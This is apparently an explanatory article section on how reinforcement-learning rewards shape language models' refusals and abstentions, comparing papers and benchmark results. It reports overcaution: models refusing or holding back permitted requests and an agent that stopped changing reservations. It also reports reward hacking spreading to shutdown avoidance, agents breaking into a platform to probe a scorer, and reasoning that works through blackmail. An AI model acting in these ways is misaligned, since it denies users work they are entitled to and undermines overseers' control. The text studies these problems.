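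One remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. It still cheated, but the other misconduct largely disappeared. This suggests that whether cheating leads to other misconduct depends on what the model takes cheating to mean, and not only on which outputs earn a reward. The instruction doesn't improve the answers, so a developer would still need to fix the verifier.

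The cheating in that study was blatant, and the model had read about it beforehand. Padding an explanation or citing famous papers is much less obviously dishonest, but mild cheating may also be unsafe. In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on examples of harmless cheating in small tasks. GPT-4.1 then also showed unrelated misconduct, such as trying to avoid being shut down. Those models imitated written examples, so the result may not apply to habits that a model discovers through reinforcement learning.

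During a test, OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test's scorer worked.

The experiments with rubrics, citations and mathematical answers measured quality and accuracy, so they can't show whether their exploits spread to sabotage or deception. This would be fairly simple to test by training one copy of a model with a planted bias and one without, then giving both the same tests of honesty and sabotage. It would be useful to compare a bias toward self-praise with one toward a harmless layout, because only self-praise involves claims about the quality of the work.

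## When do these rewards make a model refuse or hold back too much?

If refusing earns more reward on average than answering, training makes the model refuse more often, even on requests that the written policy permits. The model can become too cautious in this way without exploiting a flaw in the verifier.

### When does refusing pay?

Let p be the chance that the model's answer would be right. Answering pays better than abstaining when

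p × (reward if right) + (1 − p) × (reward if wrong) > reward for abstaining

Solving for p gives the lowest chance of success at which the model should answer:

p = (abstain − wrong) / (right − wrong)

If a right answer earns +1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 0, the confidence threshold for answering is (0 + 1)/(1 + 1), or 50%. If abstaining also earns −1, the threshold is zero and the model should always guess.

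The model doesn't need to estimate p, because GRPO compares rewards within each group. Suppose a shopper asks whether opened headphones qualify for a refund, and four rollouts give one right answer, two wrong ones and one "I don't know". The rewards are 1, −1, −1 and 0, with a mean of −0.25, so the abstention gets an advantage of about +0.3. With two right answers and one wrong one, the mean is +0.25 and the abstention's advantage is about −0.3. Training therefore favours abstaining on questions that the model usually gets wrong.

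Verifier errors can make refusing the better-rewarded choice. Suppose the shop's model gets a reward of 1 for a permitted refund, but the policy check wrongly flags 40% of permitted refunds and subtracts 2 each time. The average reward for a permitted refund is then 1 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.2. If a polite refusal gets 0.3 for being well formed and breaking no rule, the model gets more reward on average by refusing every refund.

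In this example, refusing earns more reward on average whenever the false-alarm rate multiplied by the penalty exceeds 0.7. With a penalty of 2, that happens when the check wrongly flags more than 35% of permitted refunds, but with a penalty of 10, the threshold falls to 7%. A developer who raises the penalty to deter violations therefore also needs a more accurate check.

Removing the credit for refusals would fix the problem in the example, since 0.2 is more than 0. But then a correct refusal would earn nothing either. To reward only the correct refusals, the developer has to know which requests the model should refuse.

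### Why does a refusal rate need a second number?

A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on a test made up only of forbidden requests, so researchers also test models on harmless requests that look dangerous. For example, "How do I kill a Python process?" contains a violent word but is about stopping a program. A matching forbidden request would be "How do I kill a person?" XSTest (2023) and OR-Bench (2024) are early benchmarks of excessive refusal, and researchers still use XSTest.

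*Self-ReSET* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of making reasoning models safer, and its results show why both numbers matter. The table gives the results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The first two columns give the share of harmful requests the model handled safely. The jailbreaks are harmful requests disguised to get past a model's training.

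| Training | Direct harmful requests | Jailbreaks | Harmless requests answered (XSTest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1% | 48.1% | 91.2% |
| SafeChain, imitation of examples | 61.0% | 59.6% | 99.6% |
| STAR-1, imitation of examples | 98.1% | 75.0% | 73.6% |
| Reinforcement learning with DAPO | 95.6% | 70.5% | 95.2% |
| Self-ReSET | 97.5% | 91.3% | 96.4% |

STAR-1 did best on direct harmful requests but refused about a quarter of the harmless ones. SafeChain answered nearly every harmless request, along with many harmful ones. Either method could look like the best if it were judged on only one type of request.

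DAPO and Self-ReSET used the same reward, which is 1 for any safe response except a refusal of a harmless request, and 0 otherwise. The training set contained 1,500 harmful and 1,500 harmless requests. Self-ReSET also makes the model practise recovering from its own unsafe reasoning. A separate program detects where the reasoning turns unsafe, and later rollouts start from that point.

Rewarding both types of request doesn't always reduce over-refusal. With DAPO, the share of XSTest requests that the Qwen model answered rose from 91.2% to 95.2%, but a similar Llama model's share fell from 96.4% to 91.2%. Self-ReSET raised the Llama model's share to 98.4% but lowered Qwen3-8B's from 98.8% to 96.4%.

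These percentages describe requests written to look dangerous, so over-refusal should be rarer in ordinary use. It can still account for most of a model's refusals. Suppose a shop's model receives 10,000 requests, of which 100 are forbidden, and it refuses 98% of the forbidden requests and 2% of the permitted ones. It makes 98 correct refusals and 198 wrong ones.

### Rewarding refusals and answers separately

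The reward in Zhang, Zhang and colleagues' *AlphaAlign* (2025) penalizes unnecessary refusals directly. It needs only a label for each training request, harmful or harmless. The model first reasons about whether the request is safe and then answers. If the weight of the refusal check is 1, and leaving out a small reward for using the right tags, the scheme is:

| | Model refuses | Model answers |
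|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | +1 | 0 |
| Harmless request | −1 | 0, plus a bonus for above-average helpfulness |

To compute the bonus, a reward model scores all the answers in the group and a program normalises the scores as GRPO does. Answers above the mean get their normalised score as a bonus and the others get a bonus of zero, so a mediocre answer still gets a higher reward than a refusal.

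These rewards also imply a threshold for refusing. If a request has probability h of being harmful, the expected reward for refusing is h − (1 − h), or 2h − 1. Without the bonus, the reward for answering is 0, so refusing has the higher expected reward when h is above 50%. If the bonus averages 0.4, roughly what normally distributed scores would give, the expected reward for answering is 0.4 × (1 − h) and the threshold rises to 58%.

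The researchers trained three models for fewer than 200 steps each. They measured over-refusal with harmless questions from CoCoNot, a benchmark that also includes questions a model should decline.

| Model | Successful jailbreaks, before and after | Harmless questions answered, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 31.6%, 6.4% | 88.9%, 91.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14.0%, 2.4% | 88.9%, 91.3% |
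| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.1%, 0.3% | 96.3%, 93.1% |

*AlphaAlign* claims to avoid the trade-off between safety and usefulness, and the results for the two smaller models fit that claim. But the larger model's refusals of harmless questions nearly doubled, from 3.7% to 6.9%. Training the same model on plain refusals instead raised the figure to 12.7%. Llama's gains also came with an 8.3-point drop on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics.

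The refusal check is the weakest part of the design. It compares the answer with a list of phrases such as "Sorry, I can't comply", collected from the model's early responses. Suppose the shop's model replies to a permitted refund request with "Our store staff would be the best people to ask." If that sentence isn't on the list, the reply isn't penalized and might earn a helpfulness bonus. A sensible refusal of a harmful request would earn nothing if its wording wasn't on the list. Ground-GRPO's refusal check has the same problem. The prompt tells the model to use a standard sentence, which should help at first, but training can reward the model for finding other ways to refuse. The researchers list the simple text matching among their limitations and haven't tested a better verifier.

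A better verifier still wouldn't let the model give a partial answer to a harmful request, because the label allows only a refusal.

### Scoring the answer instead of the decision

Partial answers matter because the same information can serve a good or a bad purpose. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) compares two prompts about igniting fireworks from a distance. One asks for the current, battery, wire length and resistance in technical language. The other asks for the same details but begins "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance." OpenAI's o3, which had learned when to refuse, answered the first in full and refused the second.

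Safe-completion training, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, scores what the response contains instead. Before reinforcement learning, the model studies examples of three kinds of response: a full answer, a general answer that leaves out dangerous details, and a refusal that offers alternatives. During reinforcement learning, the reward is

r = h × s

where s measures how well the response follows the safety policy and h measures how helpful it is. Both run from 0 to 1. A minor violation lowers s a little, and a serious one lowers it to 0. A response can be helpful by doing what the user asked or by explaining a refusal and suggesting something safe.

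OpenAI's revised policy allows a broad overview of how car thieves work but not a practical guide. With some invented scores, the reward might look like this:

| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical guide | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Broad overview | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Refusal with useful alternatives | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| "Sorry, I can't help" | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |

False alarms lower the average reward less when scores are multiplied than when a violation carries a large penalty. If the safety grader wrongly gives the overview 0 in 40% of cases, the overview's average reward is 0.36, which is still higher than the bare refusal's but now lower than that of the refusal with alternatives. Rewarding good refusals makes them more useful to people, but it also increases the incentive to refuse when the safety grader is unreliable.

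Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training, and also compared GPT-5 with o3. People judged responses to 2,000 real prompts about illicit behaviour without seeing OpenAI's policy. A model's win rate is the share of comparisons in which they found its response more helpful. Comparisons that neither model won were ties.

| Model | Safe responses | Win rate for helpfulness |
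|---|---|---|
| Controlled comparison, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled comparison, safe-completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3, refusal training | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5, safe-completions | 90% | 56% |

The controlled comparison is better evidence than the comparison between GPT-5 and o3, because those two models differ in many other ways. Safe-completion training also made the remaining failures less serious, with the share of responses that people rated clearly unsafe falling by a third.

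These results are less informative about over-refusal. In the controlled comparison from a larger automatic evaluation, helpfulness rose only slightly on harmless and ambiguous prompts. It rose by more than one point on a four-point scale on malicious prompts, where the model should still withhold the harmful content. A bare refusal scores 1 on this scale, general safety advice scores 2 and concrete alternatives score 3. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from better refusals, which the training reward explicitly encouraged, rather than fewer unnecessary ones. The paper doesn't report a separate over-refusal rate.

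Safe-completion training can also make a model hold back more. GPT-5 declined to give the numbers requested in the technical fireworks prompt. Instead, it pointed to safety standards and manufacturers' data, and offered a circuit template without values. That is sensible if the details are dangerous, but a professional planning a display would get less help from GPT-5's answer than from o3's.

*ALTSTEER* (2026) steers refusals towards explanations and constructive alternatives without changing which requests the model refuses. This might make an unnecessary refusal less frustrating, but the user still wouldn't get the answer.

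### Exploring the harmful interpretation first

Kim and Kumar (2026) argue in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* that models refuse too much partly because their reasoning only confirms a decision they have already made. Kim and Kumar gave four open models 1,000 harmful prompts and found that the reasoning rarely explored a harmful response. When it did, the final answer tended to be harmful too.

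Their remedy rewards the model for exploring harmful ideas in its reasoning and then giving a safe answer. On harmful prompts, the model earns up to 0.3 for harmful reasoning and up to 1 for a safe answer. On harmless prompts, the reward depends only on helpfulness. The idea is that a model can better tell whether a request calls for a harmful response if it has worked out what that response would involve.

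Getting the two rewards to work together took three attempts:

1. Kim and Kumar added the rewards and applied the total to every token. The answers quickly became safe, but the reasoning kept getting more harmful. This spread to harmless prompts and made the answers to them less helpful.
2. They skipped rollouts whose answers were already fully safe. The reasoning then became less harmful, because safe reasoning and safe answers usually went together.
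3. They computed one advantage for the reasoning tokens and another for the answer tokens. The reasoning became moderately harmful while the answers stayed safe.

SEAR-1.5B is the average of the weights of four copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way. Its combined score for resisting attacks and answering harmless requests was 0.930. The same starting model scored 0.892 when it was rewarded only for its answers, and 0.910 when the two rewards were added together.

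The combined score is a quadratic mean, √((safety² + compliance²)/2), which is a strange way to measure balance. A model that refused everything would score 0.71, and rates of 1 and 0.8 score slightly higher than 0.9 and 0.9. The separate safety and compliance rates are more informative. Compliance here also means only that the model didn't refuse, so a useless answer counts as a success.

In a separate test, Kim and Kumar replaced the start of the model's reasoning with harmful text written by another model. On one set of prompts, SEAR's answers had an average safety score of 0.901, compared with 0.869 for the model rewarded only for its answers. This supports the claim that SEAR learned to recover from harmful reasoning. The link to over-refusal is less direct because the reasoning analysis used clearly harmful prompts instead of ambiguous ones.

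The method can also produce harmful content in the reasoning. In one example, SEAR's reasoning works through how to blackmail someone before the final answer refuses. A developer who shows the reasoning to users would have to filter it, and one who monitors it for signs of misconduct would get many more alarms.

### When is "I don't know" the right answer?

Abstaining for lack of evidence is different from refusing a forbidden request. If the shop's pages don't say whether opened headphones qualify for a refund, the model should say so, even though the policy permits the question. A test that counts every "I don't know" as a refusal would mark this reply as a mistake.

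*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang et al., 2025) used the three-valued reward from the start of this section: +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. It also tested other rewards for abstaining. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, with search results provided. The threshold is the chance of being right above which answering earns more reward on average than abstaining.

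| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| −1 | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

As the formula predicts, the model abstained more when the threshold rose. When the reward for abstaining went from 0 to 0.5, abstentions rose by 9.7 points and right answers fell by 6.1. About 63% of the extra abstentions therefore replaced right answers, as we'd expect if the model had withheld answers that had a 50–75% chance of being right. The formula fits less well between −0.5 and 0, where only about 13% of the extra abstentions replaced right answers.

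Wei and colleagues conclude that a reward of 0 for abstaining is best, because it gives the highest score for right answers minus wrong ones. But that score also counts an abstention as 0, which favours the model trained with that reward. If an abstention were worth half as much as a right answer, the model trained with +0.5 would score higher, at 51.6 to 49.2. The best reward depends on how harmful a wrong answer is in a given application.

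On the hardest questions, which almost no method could answer, the model trained with a reward of 0 abstained 84.5% of the time. But some abstentions replaced right answers. When Qwen2.5-7B had to answer from memory, its average share of wrong answers on four benchmarks fell from 61.4% to 12.9%, but its share of right answers also fell, from 22.7% to 18.6%.

Fine-tuning a model to imitate abstentions can make it over-abstain much more than training it with a reward. The comparison method, R-Tuning, fine-tuned a model to say "I don't know" to training questions for which all 256 sampled answers were wrong. This worked moderately well on CRAG, but on GSM8K the model abstained on 91.3% of the problems and solved only 2.4%, down from 83.0% before training. The model trained with the three-valued reward abstained on 2.7% and solved 84.6%.

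### Abstentions that depend on the prompt

A model that has learned to abstain may do so only when the prompt asks it to. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.1 for a refusal, 0 for a wrong answer and −0.2 for a broken format. Guessing therefore scores higher than refusing, on average, whenever the model has more than a 10% chance of being right.

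This worked well in the main experiments. Qwen3-4B's right answers on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, rose from 33.7% to 45.4%, and its wrong answers fell from 65.9% to 28.9%. On the much harder SimpleQA, it ended up answering only about 15% of the questions, and about 12% of those answers were right, just above the threshold.

In a separate experiment, half of the training prompts included an instruction to say "I don't know" when a question had no answer. When the researchers removed the instruction from every prompt at test time, accuracy on unanswerable questions dropped to zero. They conclude that the model had learned to abstain only when instructed to.

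That is surprising, since half of the training prompts also lacked the instruction. Perhaps the model never abstained on those prompts during training, as may have happened with the Llama model trained with Ground-GRPO. The paper describes the experiment briefly and doesn't report how often the model abstained without the instruction before training, so we can't tell whether this explanation is right.

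The researchers recommend putting the instruction in the system prompt, the text a developer places before every conversation. This is easy, but the developer should also test the model without the instruction, because an edit to the system prompt could otherwise remove the model's caution without anyone noticing.

### Saying less to avoid mistakes

A model can also hold back by giving shorter answers. For long answers, Wang, Yang and colleagues gave the main reward only if every claim was correct, so a model could raise its chance of reward by making fewer claims. If each claim has a 95% chance of being correct, an answer with 14 claims earns the reward 49% of the time, and one with 5 claims earns it 77% of the time.

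The reward seems to have made the models hold back. On questions about a supplied document, the average number of claims per answer fell from 14.2 to 5.4 for one model and from 8.5 to 4.2 for another, even though the reward included a small penalty for answers with little information. Replacing that penalty with a reward for matching the original model's number of claims made the answers longer but less accurate.

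The accuracy figures can understate this loss, because a refusal to write a long answer contains no false claims and so counts as correct. On FactScore, a test of factual long answers, Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 5.0% to 44.2%. But the trained model refused about 30% of the questions, so only around 14% of its responses were answers with every claim correct, which is still an improvement but a much smaller one.

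The model also learns to be cautious before it learns to answer more questions correctly. In the first 40 training steps, wrong answers on TriviaQA fell sharply while right answers hardly increased. Right answers rose steadily only after that, so stopping training early may produce a model that is more cautious than it needs to be.

### Is some over-refusal worth accepting?

Some over-refusal is the right choice when violations are very harmful. If a violation does harm V and an unnecessary refusal does harm U, refusing is better when the chance of a violation is above U/(U + V). If a violation is 99 times as harmful as an unnecessary refusal, the model should refuse whenever that chance exceeds 1%. Most of the requests it refuses near that threshold will be harmless, but refusing them will still do less harm overall than answering them.

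When a request involves dangerous biology, a mistaken refusal is easier to fix than a harmful answer. A student who gets no answer can ask a teacher, but nobody can take back instructions for making a weapon. Likewise, when an agent sends money to strangers, a delayed payment is usually easier to fix than a stolen one.

The main objection is that the harm from over-refusal is easy to miss. A forbidden refund appears in the shop's accounts, but there may be no record of a customer who gives up after an unnecessary refusal. Refusing can also look like following the rules. Yu's airline agent had no violations because it had stopped changing reservations. If a developer sees only the violations, U will look close to zero and almost any amount of refusing will seem justified.

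Over-refusal also doesn't always make a model safer. In the *Self-ReSET* comparison, STAR-1 refused 26.4% of harmless requests and failed on 25.0% of jailbreaks, while Self-ReSET refused 3.6% and failed on 8.7%. Before accepting over-refusal for the sake of safety, developers should check whether another training method reduces both over-refusal and jailbreak failures.

The consequences of a mistake also vary between actions, so a single confidence threshold makes little sense. The shop could let its model issue small refunds when it is fairly confident that the policy allows them, and pass large or unusual ones to staff. Training would then need to reward a justified handover more than a refusal, and a correct refund more than either, or the model could learn to hand over everything.
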